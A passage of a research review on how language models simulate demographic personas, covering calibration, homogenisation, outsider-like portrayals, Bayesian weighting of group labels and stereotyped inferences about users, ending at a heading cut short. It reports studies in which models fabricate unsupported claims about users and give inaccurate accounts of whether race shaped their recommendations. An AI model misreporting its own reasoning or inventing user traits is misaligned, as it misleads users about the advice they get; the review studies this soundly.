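The persona effect is the change in log odds when one attribute of the persona changes. If the model chooses A 40% of the time with a cautious persona and 60% with a daring one, the log odds are −0.41 and 0.41, so the effect is 0.81. On this scale, a change from 98% to 99% is about as large as one from 50% to 67%. So when the model already gives the same answer almost every time, changing an attribute can have a large effect in log odds but move the probability by only a percentage point or so.

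Training changed the effects of some persona attributes much more than others, so no single multiplier could convert the effects in a base model into those in the trained one. The researchers tested 57 attributes, including demographics, values and habits, on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. The average effect in the trained models was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in the base models. In OLMo-3, the first stage of further training, in which the model learns from example responses, strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effects of gender for all three types of question.

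A researcher who compared the two versions of OLMo-3 on gender would therefore conclude that training flattens differences between personas, but comparing them on most other attributes would lead to the opposite conclusion. In six of the seven pairs, separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question also predicted the effects on new questions better than a single multiplier did. The improvement was modest, and statistically secure only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. In the three models whose training the researchers could follow stage by stage, a later stage that trains the model to prefer some responses over others came much closer to changing all effects by the same factor.

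These comparisons are between two versions of a model, so they don't show which version simulates people better. The researchers tested that using American opinion surveys. In all eight model families, the trained version reacted more strongly to personas than the other version, but in six it matched people's answers clearly less well. The largest loss was 1.41 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), which means the trained version typically gave people's real answers only about a quarter as much probability as the other version did (e^−1.41 ≈ 0.24).

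The researchers easily removed most of this loss by dividing all of a model's log odds by one number, called the temperature, which they chose to fit human answers to other questions. After this calibration, the more responsive version was at most 0.005 nats worse in any of the eight families. Human data for 32 questions were enough to find a suitable temperature. The trained models had been far too certain, but this doesn't prove that their group differences in particular were too large, because dividing by the temperature also shrinks the certainty that all groups share.

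### Errors of size and errors of order

Calibration could not correct the direction of group differences. The researchers split the survey respondents in half and used the first half to find 141 clear differences, each of at least 5 percentage points, between people who differed in religious attendance, marital status, volunteering or whether they lived in a metropolitan area. In the second half, 95% of these differences ran in the same direction. The trained models got the direction right for only 57 to 70% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. For three of the seven models, the researchers could not establish that the model did better than guessing.

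Further training was not the cause, since the base models scored between 54 and 70%. Only Llama 3.1 changed significantly, improving by 16 points.

Calibration can shrink an exaggerated difference between groups, but it can't correct one that runs in the wrong direction. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes to a question, and a model gives 95% and 5%. Dividing the model's log odds by about 7.3 turns these figures into 60% and 40%. If the model gives 5% and 95% instead, the same division produces 40% and 60%, which is still the wrong way round. Dividing by any positive number keeps the two groups in the same order, so calibration can at best bring both figures close to 50%.

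Rescaling can even turn exaggeration into flattening. If a researcher multiplies a model's simulated group differences by the number that minimizes the squared errors, the slope becomes *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the simulated and real differences. For example, a model with a correlation of 0.5 whose differences vary three times as much as the real ones has a slope of 1.5, so it exaggerates. After this rescaling its slope is 0.25, so it flattens. Only a model with the right pattern ends up with differences of the right size. On the four attributes in the direction test, the calibrated models in the September study covered only 12 to 29% of the distance between a 50/50 guess and a perfect match with people.

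The test behind the scores of 57 to 70% counted the direction of every simulated difference, however tiny, and the direction of a negligible difference is close to random. The scores therefore don't mean that the models consistently reversed a third of the differences. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the typical model showed no clear difference in 55% of cases, and about one in nine of its clear differences ran the wrong way. If half of the unclear differences ran the right way by chance, about 68% of the total would be correct, near the top of the range in the September study. Much of the apparent error in direction may therefore come from models flattening differences until only noise remains.

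The September results cover small models with downloadable weights, from Llama 3.1 and Mistral to Qwen3.5. Newer and larger models seem to reverse fewer of the real differences between groups. In the audit's Pew survey, OLMo 3 7B reversed 25% of them and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 10%, while Gemma 4 31B reversed about 2% and GPT-6.1 Terra about 1%. Both newer models still missed around 40% of the differences, and a test that also scored the direction of those would probably find more errors.

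With political labels, the newest models mainly get the size of the difference between parties wrong, and researchers can correct that if they have human data for the same questions. In the November study that included GPT-6.1-Sol, the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match the real distribution within each party. This necessarily removes the excess gap between parties, but it doesn't fix the unrealistic links between a simulated person's opinions on different issues.

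## Variety within groups, and whether personas sound like members or outsiders

A model can get a group's average right and still describe the group badly. Its simulated members may agree with one another far more than real members do (homogenisation), or they may sound the way outsiders imagine the group. Many studies would miss both problems. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Fourteen compared the simulation with human data. All of these checked averages, but only nine checked how much behaviour varied. Most of those nine found that the simulated behaviour varied less than human behaviour.

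### Groups that come close to unanimity

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured homogenisation on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, about when abortion should be legal and about policy toward unauthorised immigrants. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. The researchers divided respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. They gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 a persona for each subgroup and recorded the probability of every answer. The table shows the share of subgroups in which more than 95% gave the same answer.

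| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | Lower than the others |

The figures for real respondents are too high because the subgroups are small. The survey split about 6,500 people into 395 subgroups, an average of 16 each, and included only 46 Muslims and 40 Hindus. A subgroup with one respondent is unanimous by definition. Another of the study's measures confirms the problem: two randomly drawn answers about abortion from the same subgroup match 70% of the time when every subgroup counts equally, but only 44% of the time when larger subgroups count for more. Llama 70B's 40% is therefore not evidence of realistic variety, and all four models are probably more homogenised than the table suggests.

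To get more varied answers when simulating a group such as men, Li and colleagues propose querying every detailed subgroup and combining the answers according to each subgroup's size. GPT-4's answers do vary more this way, but the extra variety comes partly from mistakes. When personas included at most sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice, which half of real respondents chose. Once the personas also included religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Only 23% of real respondents chose that answer.

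### Simulating people one at a time

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much richer description of each person restores the missing variety. It used digital twins, which are personas that simulate particular people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was given each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and demographics. The people then took part in 19 new studies, and their twins answered the same questions.

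The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant for 140 of them. In the study about fees and surcharges, the twins' fairness judgments were close to people's on average but varied less. The twins also exaggerated liberals' support for regulating such fees.

The extra information slightly raised the average correlation between twins' and people's answers, from 0.15 for personas with only 14 demographic facts to 0.20. But the twins' answers were no closer to people's on the scale than the demographic personas' answers were.

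Some of the twins' lack of variety is to be expected from good guesses. Guesses that minimize squared error and correlate at *r* with the real answers have a standard deviation *r* times the human one. The table shows three sets of guesses with the correct average, for a correlation of 0.2 and a human variance of 1.

| Guesses | Spread ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The average, for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
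| The best guess about each person | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| As varied as real people | 1 | 1.60 |

When individuals are this hard to predict, a model cannot both make the best guess about each person and reproduce the group's variety. Better models may not remove this conflict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to each question, and the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29.

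### Why models favour typical answers

Li and colleagues propose that homogenisation arises because training leads models to always give a group's majority answer. Like the lookup table in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a model that does this matches more of the group's members than one that reproduces their disagreement. The researchers prove that this is the best strategy for any number of opinions.

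The proof is correct but applies only if training rewards matches, and a model's initial training on text does not. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. If 60% of the relevant texts say yes, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives yes a probability of 60%. At 99% the penalty rises to 1.85. This training therefore favours the proportions in the text, which may differ from those in the population.

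The training that turns a model into an assistant is a more likely cause. Developers have people compare responses and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that these people tend to choose the more typical response even when both are equally correct. The usual training method also penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. For equally good answers, the result is

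new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", α measures how strongly people favour typical answers and β is the strength of the penalty. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. A 60/40 split then becomes 77/23, and an 80/20 split becomes 98/2, so small minorities almost vanish.

Training on example responses, which usually comes before this stage, has a less consistent effect. In the same paper's experiments, it could leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the examples.

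### Why a higher temperature is a poor cure

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, would make responses from GPT-4 personas of Black and White women and men more varied. At a temperature of 1.4, the text became nonsense but was still less varied than what people wrote by three of four measures.

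Raising the temperature adds little variety when a model almost always gives the same answer. If a persona gives one of two answers with a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1, the probability is still 99.3% at 1.4, and lowering it to 80% would take a temperature of about 5. If the setting applies to every word, the text becomes incoherent long before the temperature reaches 5.

A researcher can get around this by applying a high temperature only to the probabilities of the survey options. The answers then vary as much as one likes, but the variety is of the wrong kind. The variance of a simulated group's answers has two parts:

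total variance = variance between personas' average answers + average variance of one persona's repeated answers

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the answers the same personas give on two occasions. It equals the variance between personas divided by the total variance. Suppose real people's answers have a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from lasting differences between people, and a model's personas have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.2 comes from lasting differences. The personas' spread ratio is 0.5, and their reliability is 0.8, the same as people's. If the researcher adds random variation to the personas' answers until their total variance reaches 1, the spread ratio rises to 1, but the reliability falls to 0.2.

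This matters when the researcher wants to know which opinions go together, or whether people change their minds. It may not matter when each persona answers a single question once, because nobody can then tell a lasting opinion from a random one.

### Asking for the distribution first

A researcher can also use verbalized sampling, which means having the model state the whole distribution of answers, as Meister and colleagues did, and then sampling from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

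*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) tested the method on three models with World Values Survey data from Turkey. With ordinary persona prompts, the spread ratio was between 0.40 and 0.56, meaning the answers were about half as varied as real ones. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 made no difference in the one model where this was tested. When the models stated the distribution instead, the ratio rose to between 1.26 and 1.37, or about a third more varied than real answers, but the overall fit still improved by 7 to 10 points out of 100. A further correction that narrowed the distribution without moving its average lowered the ratio to 1.11 and improved the fit by another 2 points.

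Despite the better fit, Özkan's further tests of one model suggest that it mostly fails to match opinions to the people who hold them. Asking for a subgroup's distribution worked no better than using the national one. A relevant change to the prompt moved the average by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49. The method also came within about 5 percentage points of a past Turkish election result, which Özkan attributes to memorization. The extra variety is therefore more than noise at the national level, but there is little evidence that it reflects real disagreement within particular groups.

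Özkan's full procedure adds a step that assigns each simulated person an answer consistent with both the stated distribution and that person's profile. The procedure needs only one query per question, however large the simulated population is. But the answers within each subgroup depend on the assignment rule, and the total distribution can't show whether that rule is right.

### Giving personas hidden leanings

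*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* instead makes the personas differ in lasting ways. Besides demographics, party and ideology, the researchers give each persona randomly drawn leanings. A persona follows politics closely, somewhat or rarely, and cares more or less about each of six values, such as tradition or fairness. It may also depart from its party on particular issues. One Democrat in the simulation is noticeably more liberal than similar people on banking regulation but somewhat more conservative on climate policy. Personas that rarely follow politics depart from the party line most often, consistent with research on real voters.

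The researchers then sharpen each persona's probabilities, as lowering the temperature would, and adjust the totals to match real answers within each party.

To tell variety from noise, the researchers used a survey whose respondents had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. People switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Personas based on Qwen3.8-27B switched in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases with other remedies, such as a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse or invented life stories. A campaign that tested a message on these personas would see apparent changes of opinion that were only noise. With hidden leanings, the figure was 7.4%. Personas based on Gemma 4 26B switched in only 0.4% of cases, making them more stable than real people.

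Noise can also make a simulation look better than it is. Simulated opinions on different issues are too closely linked, and random answers pull all correlations toward zero, so adding noise brings the links closer to the human level. The researchers therefore compared methods at the same reliability, 90% of the human figure, and measured how far each method's correlations between questions were from people's. On the ten-day survey with Qwen, the error was 1.65 with hidden leanings and 2.15 with the best alternative, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. Hidden leanings also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of model and survey. Giving the personas random hobbies and routines instead produced an error of 2.10, so longer descriptions alone don't explain the improvement.

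This is good evidence that the method produces lasting differences rather than noise. But those differences come from the researchers' random draws and the human totals, not from any information in the model about how Democrats disagree. Applying the same leanings directly to ordinary personas' answer probabilities worked almost as well with Qwen (1.74), but it barely helped with Gemma. The method reproduces patterns in a population, not the opinions of particular people, and the researchers have tested it only on American politics.

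### Members, imitators and models

Even a suitably varied set of personas may describe a group as outsiders see it. Most writers don't state their identity in their text, and someone who mentions "a blind person" may well be sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson therefore expected personas to resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' accounts.

The study had 3,200 participants for 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members wrote as themselves and 100 non-members wrote as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, wrote 100 answers for each persona. One question was what it is like to have that identity in American society, and others were about views on two political topics. Some participants and personas also judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote complaints in a positive way.

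The researchers removed words that named the identity and compared the texts in six ways. Two measures used shared words, two used numerical representations of meaning, and two used five-point ratings of things such as how hard the writer's life seemed. The table shows in how many comparisons, across all four models, the persona was significantly closer to the imitators than to the members.

| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political views (of 48) |
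|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

The researchers suggest that outsiders mention these groups' identities more often than members do. White Americans, for example, rarely mention being White. The effect did not appear in the more constrained tasks of judging and rewriting messages.

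Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models' answers were less varied than members' answers for nearly every group and measure. They counted unusual words and phrases, measured how far apart the texts were in meaning and how widely they spread overall, and checked how many of the five ratings appeared among 100 answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three. Non-binary personas often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as though all non-binary people had the same experience. Among the real participants, one used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

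This lack of variety complicates the comparison with imitators. For measures based on the average distance between texts,

average squared distance = (distance between the two averages)² + variance of model texts + variance of human texts

People tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, so their imitations of another group may well be less varied than texts by its members. If so, the model will seem closer to the imitators even when its average text lies exactly between the two groups.

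Some participants had also probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One researcher read eight sets of answers and suspected chatbot use in 8 of the 100 imitations of women but none of the women's own answers, and in 6 imitations of non-binary people but only 2 of non-binary people's own answers. Some of the measures compare each model text with the most similar human text, so a few chatbot-written imitations could account for many of the closest matches. This is a serious concern for those two groups, but less so for the White personas, because 23 of 24 comparisons agreed, including those based only on ratings.

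When the prompt used "Darnell Pierre" or "Ebony Washington" instead of "a Black man" or "a Black woman", the models' answers were often closer to what Black participants had written, although there were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama 2. Names made less difference for White personas. The researchers think names helped because text on the internet often carries its author's name but rarely their race. A name may also be a weaker cue than a label, as with the surnames that Lutz and colleagues tested, which would produce the same result by leading the model to write less about being Black.

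Demographic labels aren't necessary if the aim is only a wide range of reactions, for instance to an imaginary app. For all four models, descriptions based on hobbies, personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range as demographic labels did.

### How an accurate average can still misrepresent a group

When GPT-4 answered the question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it might see the issue differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. If such personas favoured exactly the same immigration policies, on average, as Americans with impaired vision, their survey score would be perfect. Their explanation for these views would still be wrong, because it treats eyesight as the source of a political opinion.

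Outsiders may also emphasise different concerns from members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that relatives and carers of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while many autistic people would prefer accommodations and less stigma. A model trained mainly on text by relatives and carers could correctly estimate how many autistic people have jobs or live alone, but still express the relatives' and carers' priorities when it speaks as an autistic person.

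A member's account is direct evidence of that member's own experience and opinions, but research on national character suggests that members can be as wrong as anyone else about what their group thinks. A persona's first-person account should therefore be compared with what a range of members write about themselves, and a claim about the group's average with a survey.

### What to compare with when no good survey exists

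National surveys often include too few members of small groups, and many have never asked the question a researcher is interested in. A small new sample can still be very useful, especially for detecting homogenisation. If the answers roughly follow a normal curve, the margin of error for a standard deviation estimated from *n* members is about

1.96 / √(2(*n* − 1))

as a share of its value. With 100 members it is 14%, and with only 16 it is 36%. Even 16 people would usually be enough to show that a group of personas with half the real spread is too uniform, though not to establish a spread ratio of 0.9.

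The score depends on who the model is compared with, more than the formula suggests. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson could study only groups they could recruit in sufficient numbers through an online platform, and blind people who take surveys there may differ from those who don't. Members' forum posts have a similar problem, because people who write about an identity online probably think about it more than most members do. Outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute, because a model that repeats outsiders' mistakes would score well. Comparing two halves of the members' sample shows what score a perfect simulation would get.

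When human data are limited, Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the simulation with whatever evidence exists and making more modest claims. In one experiment they describe, players guess a number and try to hit two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66 but made less common guesses far too rarely. A researcher could reasonably use the simulation to identify popular guesses, but not to estimate what share of people make each one. If no comparable data exist for a group, a persona's answers can suggest questions to ask its members but are not evidence of what they think.

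## Applying group knowledge to one person

A survey can measure a group's average and spread, but a chatbot usually talks to one member at a time. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on why people label the same text differently, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. An accurate belief about a group is still evidence about its members, but it is often weak and matters less as one learns more about the person.

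### What a group label adds to other evidence

Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B hold a certain view. Someone from one of these groups then makes a remark that is nine times likelier to come from a person who holds the view than from one who doesn't. Psychologists call such facts about a particular person individuating information. Bayes' theorem combines them with the group figures:

odds after the remark = odds before the remark × likelihood ratio

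The odds are the probability that the person holds the view divided by the probability that they don't. The remark multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 9 here. For a member of group A, the odds rise from 60/40, or 1.5, to 13.5, which is a probability of 93%. For a member of group B, they rise from 1 to 9, or 90%. The remark therefore reduces the difference the group label makes from ten percentage points to three.

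| Evidence about the person | Member of A | Member of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Remark three times likelier from someone who holds the view | 82% | 75% | 7 points |
| Remark nine times likelier from someone who holds the view | 93% | 90% | 3 points |
| Remark nine times likelier from someone who doesn't | 14% | 10% | 4 points |

If the groups are equally large, someone who ignored the label would estimate 92% after the remark in the third row, less than two points off for either group. The label wouldn't improve a yes-or-no guess in any of the four rows, even the one without a remark, because "yes" is at least as good a guess as "no" for both groups.

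Group labels matter more when the groups differ greatly. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other held the view, someone who made the same remark would have a 99% chance of holding it in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. The calculation also assumes that the remark means the same thing in both groups. If many members of A make it out of politeness, it might be only three times as likely from members who hold the view as from those who don't. A member of A who made the remark would then have an 82% chance of holding the view, compared with 90% for a member of B, even though 60% of A and only 50% of B hold it.

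### How people combine the two

Jussim and colleagues argue that many everyday judgments are approximately Bayesian. In their example, someone who believes that men are six feet tall on average learns that a particular man is 5 feet 5 inches. The average is then irrelevant to judging his height. Most facts about people are less conclusive. Even good intelligence tests don't predict school results perfectly, so an accurate belief about the group can still improve a prediction about one student.

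Critics such as Bernard Whitley and Mary Kite, whom Jussim and colleagues quote, warn that relying on stereotypes to judge individuals may cause serious errors. There is some evidence for this, and some that stereotypes can make such judgments more accurate. In a 1981 experiment, people remembered a person's behaviour more accurately when they knew the person's occupation (librarian or waitress) than when they didn't. In a 2013 study of guesses about whether men were gay, conservatives relied more on stereotypes than liberals did, and were more accurate about men who fitted the stereotype but less accurate about men who didn't. Jussim and colleagues acknowledge that only a handful of studies have tested whether stereotypes make judgments of individuals more accurate.

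The two sides also disagree about whether people give group membership the right weight. In a summary of the research, Jussim calls the biasing effect of stereotypes on judgments of individuals one of the smallest effects in social psychology, and reliance on individuating information one of the largest. *The use of stereotypes and individuating information in political person perception* (Crawford, Jussim and colleagues, 2011) found that people gave priority to whatever was most directly relevant to the judgment, whether a person's party or their position on an issue.

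These findings show that people don't ignore individuating information, but not that they weigh it correctly. In the example above, the label should count for three points after the strong remark. Someone who let it count for six would show a small effect but still give the label twice its proper weight.

In *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) found that group statistics influenced people's judgments even on problems where those statistics had no bearing on the right answer. The same researchers also asked people about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, only one of whom was a doctor. Sex is relevant here because some people who perform surgery are not doctors. Since more men than women are doctors, the man was more likely to be the doctor. According to the Association for Psychological Science's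 *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics*, people made this judgment themselves but considered it immoral and incompetent in others. This supports Jussim's claim that people use statistics about groups, while the 2017 study shows that they also do so when the statistics are irrelevant.

Results also depend on how researchers measure beliefs. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, taught people facts about a man and a woman that either fitted gender stereotypes or contradicted them. People's stated beliefs followed the facts in both cases. Their implicit beliefs, which researchers measure indirectly, did not change when the facts contradicted the stereotype. But Union College summarises experiments on racial stereotypes in which informative facts about a person reduced or removed bias on both kinds of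 measure. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on implicit judgments as mixed. Jussim and colleagues add that indirect measures often rely on reaction times, which, unlike estimates, can't be right or wrong.

### How much demographic facts explain

A label is useful for judging one person to the extent that it explains the variation between people. Some of the best data come from annotation, in which people rate texts, for example for offensiveness, to help train AI systems. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten collections of such ratings and separated the effect of the text from that of persona variables, meaning the annotators' demographics and, in some collections, their attitudes and habits. Persona variables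 explained between 0.5 and 10.6% of the variation in the ratings, and the texts explained up to about 70%. Much of the rest was unexplained.

If a set of facts explains a share *R*² of the variation, the typical error of the best prediction from those facts, relative to the error of predicting the average for everyone, is

√(1 − *R*²)

With an *R*² of 10%, the error is still 95% as large as it would be without the predictors. For comparison, Hu and Collier explained 71.9% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election, which reduces the error by almost half, but they used the voters' attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics.

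Hu and Collier also tested persona prompts on 21 questions from the same election survey. The models' answers matched people's answers better when the persona variables explained more of the variation in people's answers. The best large model they highlight captured 81% of the variation that a regression on the human data could explain. When the variables explained less than 10% of the variation, including them often did not improve the models' answers. Persona prompting may therefore sometimes fail because the persona contains little information about the answer, even if the model has accurate knowledge of the group.

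Later work supports the low estimates but doesn't show that they hold in every case. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a small Llama model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of how the same people would rate new texts, but adding an identification number improved them much more. For people who were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference. The improvement had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually.

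*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined four collections of ratings of harmful language. In two of them, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own after the analysis accounted for differences between individuals. Combinations of characteristics sometimes mattered. In one collection, older conservatives gave lower ratings on average than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so an average over everyone could hide both patterns.

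By contrast, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports strong demographic effects in some collections, especially of age. It finds notable effects of age and occupation even in offensiveness ratings that Maurer and colleagues also analysed. A likely reason for the difference is that each of the 262 annotators rated about 50 texts. If one older annotator is unusually strict, an analysis that treats those 50 ratings as independent may attribute the strictness to age. But Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method that shrinks small effects toward zero, so it could miss real ones.

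How well group membership predicts one person's answer also depends on the topic. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, annotators' ideology was most closely related to whether they labelled a post as speculation. That association (Cramér's *V* of 0.27) corresponds to about 7% of the variation. Labels for satire hardly differed between groups.

Opinion surveys show a similar range. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explain 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that a model can't distinguish people with identical demographic profiles, however much they disagree. Adding their answers to other questions can distinguish them, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found for attitudes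 to retirement.

Caricature makes the problem worse. If a model put the shares in groups A and B at 80% and 30% instead of 60% and 50%, the remark in the earlier example would raise its estimates to 97% and 79%. Its estimates for two people who said the same thing would then differ by 18 points, when they should differ by three.

### What models invent about their users

Chatbots that remember their users have to infer what a person is like from a few facts. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested this with 150 invented users. Each user had a profile of 15 attributes, but the models received only three short statements from it. One user, for example, was a software engineer who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a cup of coffee. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing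 a dating profile or describing the user's home.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories:

- Grounded claims restate what the user said, such as that the engineer enjoys climbing.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. A user who mentions watching a series until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- Stereotype claims rely on a group or occupation, such as a "modern and functional" apartment for a software engineer.
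- Fabricated claims have no basis in the statements, such as that the engineer is looking for a partner who loves adventure.

Sun and colleagues count stereotype and fabricated claims as unsupported. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on whether a claim was supported in 95% of cases. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B.

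A third of the users fitted common stereotypes, a third contradicted them and the rest were neutral. One user who contradicted them was a male kindergarten teacher who knitted scarves and lifted 500 pounds.

| User | Stereotype claims | Fabricated claims | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

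The 7.8-point gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical users suggests that models rely on stereotypes, but less so when the user's own statements contradict them. Stereotype claims account for about two-thirds of the gap. Neutral users received nearly as many of these claims as stereotypical users did, so models seem to make fewer of them only when given evidence against the stereotype.

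The gap appeared in all 12 models, but all were tested on the same 50 users of each type, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 separate tests would be. The counter-stereotypical users' statements may also have been more distinctive, which would give a model more real information to write about. A cleaner test would change one statement and keep everything else about the user the same.

Among unsupported claims, fabrications unrelated to stereotypes outnumbered stereotypes for every type of user. These fabrications made up 72% of the unsupported claims about stereotypical users and 79% of those about counter-stereotypical ones. Removing every stereotype would still leave about three in ten claims unsupported. The share of unsupported claims varied by task. It was 57.8% in descriptions of the user's home, though a request to describe an unseen home is partly a request to invent one.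 It was 27.0% in gift suggestions, which could build on stated hobbies. In letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims were fabricated and only 7.8% were stereotypes, probably because such letters normally praise specific achievements.

These rates measure whether claims are supported, so a stereotype claim counts as unsupported even if it matches the user's full profile. Many software engineers may well have modern apartments, but a model that states as fact that a particular engineer has one is overstating what the group pattern shows.

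The difference matters more if the model stores the claim. If it guesses from the label alone that a member of group A holds the view, saves the guess, and later reads it as though the user had made the remark, its estimate would rise from 60% to 93% without any new information. In a small pilot with two users, Sun and colleagues saw something similar. GPT-5.5 kept a note about a user's "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt encouraged this error by telling models to keep earlier notes unless a new message contradicted them.

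### Recommendations that change with the user's identity

Group knowledge can also change the advice a user gets. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), others only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no sign of it. The researchers looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in US government data.

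Stating a user's race had a large effect, except for White users. Hints about race had a smaller effect, which was consistent for activities and organisations associated with a race but minimal for dialect. Hints are also less reliable evidence than a stated race. If a hint makes it 70% likely that someone belongs to group A and 30% likely that they belong to group B, the probability that they hold the view in the earlier example is 57%, only two percentage points higher than if nothing were known about them.

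When Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations, the answers were unreliable. GPT-4o's recommended neighbourhoods were 12.5% Black on average when users gave no sign of their race. For Black users, the figure was 35.6% when the model acknowledged an influence and 15.9% when it denied one. Across the seven models, even when the model denied an influence, the average was 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black users than for users who gave no sign of their race. Because these are averages, a denial may be true for many users, but they cannot tell from the answer whether it is true for them.

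The recommendations also treated members of a group as too alike. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the study's three cities, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained over half. Even if a list matched where Black residents live, it might not match where a particular Black user wants to live, because landlords and lenders long kept Black Americans out of many areas.

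The seven models are old, but newer work points to the same problem. Sun and colleagues cite *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) as part of the evidence that models can keep making stereotyped inferences about users even when users explicitly say who they are.

In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, requests with no signs of race got recommendations that closely resembled those for White users, so removing those signs didn't make the advice neutral. White users got much the same lists whether or not they mentioned their race, but other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that reflected it.

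## What an aligned model should express

Giving every user the same list of neighbourhoods doesn't serve them all equally well, but giving them different lists because of their race can stereotype them. Even perfectly accurate information about every group difference wouldn't solve this problem, because a model could still express a difference where it did harm or leave one out where it was important. Researchers and developers have made three main proposals for what a model should express: the real distribution of answers, no group differences, or whatever suits the purpose.

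### Matching the real distribution

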